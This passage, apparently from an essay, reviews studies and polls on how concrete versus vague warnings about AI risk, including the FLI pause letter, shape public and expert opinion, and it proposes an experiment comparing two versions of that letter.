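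Some stories described the harm vividly but did not explain how it came about. Participants complained that their satellite story described a ruined day without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could prevent it. In the science experiment, some participants became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about funding policy. A letter with a moving example could fail in the same way if it did not connect the example to its request. The examples in FLI's 2023 FAQ had this weakness.

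The experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards, and the effects may have faded. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system as a whole, so they cannot tell how much of the effect came from the details, the personal connection or the effort of writing.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found that concrete examples broadened people's view of the possible dangers rather than narrowing it to the ones described. The researchers asked people what harm medical AI might do and sorted the answers into 17 types. People who had read no stories mostly named worse health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Those who had read stories named a wider range, and those who had also discussed them named the widest.

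The researchers measured the range by Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. If pᵢ is the share of answers of type i, then:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₇ log₂ p₁₇)

The scores were 2.329 without a story, 2.927 with one and 3.701 with a story and discussion. The answers were therefore as varied as if people had spread them evenly over 5, 7.6 and 13 types of harm (2 raised to the power of each score), so discussion added more than reading did. An open letter can start a discussion but cannot make its readers take part. Naming more harms also doesn't mean that people have judged correctly which ones matter.

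### Experts who read different arguments

The pause letter also depended on persuading experts, who might respond to arguments differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. He assigned each of them at random to read one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why advanced AI may be hard to control
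- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk, for comparison

Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

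This is very weak evidence that the choice of argument does not matter. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the effects Ashkinaze and colleagues found. Asking the same people before and after helps, but probably not enough. The texts differed in author, age and style as well as in detail.

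Participants' comments show how experts reject specific claims. One dismissed the assigned text as containing "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others criticized extending a trend line into the future, and one pointed out that extending the trend in computer chips far enough would produce impossibly small transistors. Each objected to a particular step, which the writer could defend or correct, but nobody could object in this way to the pause letter's question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

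Field asked experts how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The idea is central to many accounts of how people could lose control of AI, but 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard of it. If FLI expected readers of the pause letter to supply the missing argument themselves, many could not have done so, even if they worked in AI.

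Experts who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that sceptics may not have read the research, but it could also be that people who were already worried had more reason to read it. Only about 10 per cent of those he contacted took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

### What the polls asked

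On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and quoted FLI's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69 per cent were in favour and 13 per cent were against.

The forum post *New survey 46 of Americans are concerned about extinction* pointed out that the poll's wording may have swayed people. The pollster then gave three groups different versions of the question. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, compared the results with those of its own poll of 2,444 adults.

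| Poll, April 2023 | What the question told people | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, citing "profound risks" | 69% |
| Same firm, second poll | Nothing about the letter | 58% |
| | The signatories' case | 61% |
| | The signatories' case and a reply from opponents | 60% |
| Elsey and Moss | "Some" technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% |

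In the second poll, telling people about the letter raised support by only three percentage points, which may be due to chance. Most Americans who supported a pause apparently did not need FLI's argument. Some respondents had probably heard of the letter before, so the poll cannot measure how much the letter had already influenced opinion. Support was lower in Elsey and Moss's poll, where 25 per cent were opposed, probably in part because a fifth of their respondents chose a neutral answer, which the 3 April poll did not offer.

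Giving a time frame made a much larger difference to people's answers than the letter did. When the pollster asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without saying when, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss asked about extinction within 50 years, 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely, and only 9 per cent did when the period was 10 years. The answer options differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, more people will probably agree with a warning that something may "eventually" happen than with one that gives a time frame.

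In June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 American adults the full extinction statement. It estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. But 68 per cent worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives, a share that had barely fallen since April. Half put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15 per cent or less, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Some very high answers raised the average to 26 per cent.

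Many people therefore accepted that extinction should be a global priority while thinking it unlikely and seldom worrying about it. This fits the fact that agreeing with the statement did not require them to do anything. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement with the statement might not carry over to particular policies. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among those who disagreed, many thought other threats were more urgent and 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

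In another 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had the same pollster ask voters about the speed of AI development. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow it down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares a short version of the question with a more detailed one. Support for slowing down was 72 per cent in both, but support for speeding up was 15 per cent in the detailed version, compared with 8 per cent in the short one. The extra detail seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds and moved them towards speeding up.

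All of these polls date from the first months of public debate, before most people had much experience with AI. FLI's 2025 poll on superintelligence also found majority support for limits, which suggests that this support has lasted. But that poll covered a different proposal, and FLI was campaigning for it.

### Comparing two versions of one letter

None of these studies gave people a vague and a specific version of the same expert letter. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger, Trippenbach and colleagues the theme, and Field the whole text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, says little research has examined how people revise their beliefs after hearing structured arguments about AI risk.

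A simple experiment could directly test how vague and concrete warnings affect opinion. Researchers could show one group the pause letter as FLI published it, and another group the same letter with its question about propaganda replaced by what testers found on that subject, as reported in OpenAI's system card. The signatories and the request would stay the same. Researchers would then ask both groups whether they supported the pause, what they thought it was meant to prevent, and whether they believed the warning.

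The test would need about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in support, like the one in the second April poll. That is affordable for an online survey of the public. It would be much harder to find out whether a more specific letter would have gained or lost expert signatures, because experts are hard to recruit. Field wrote to 1,090 of them, and only 87 got as far as giving their opinion of what they had read.
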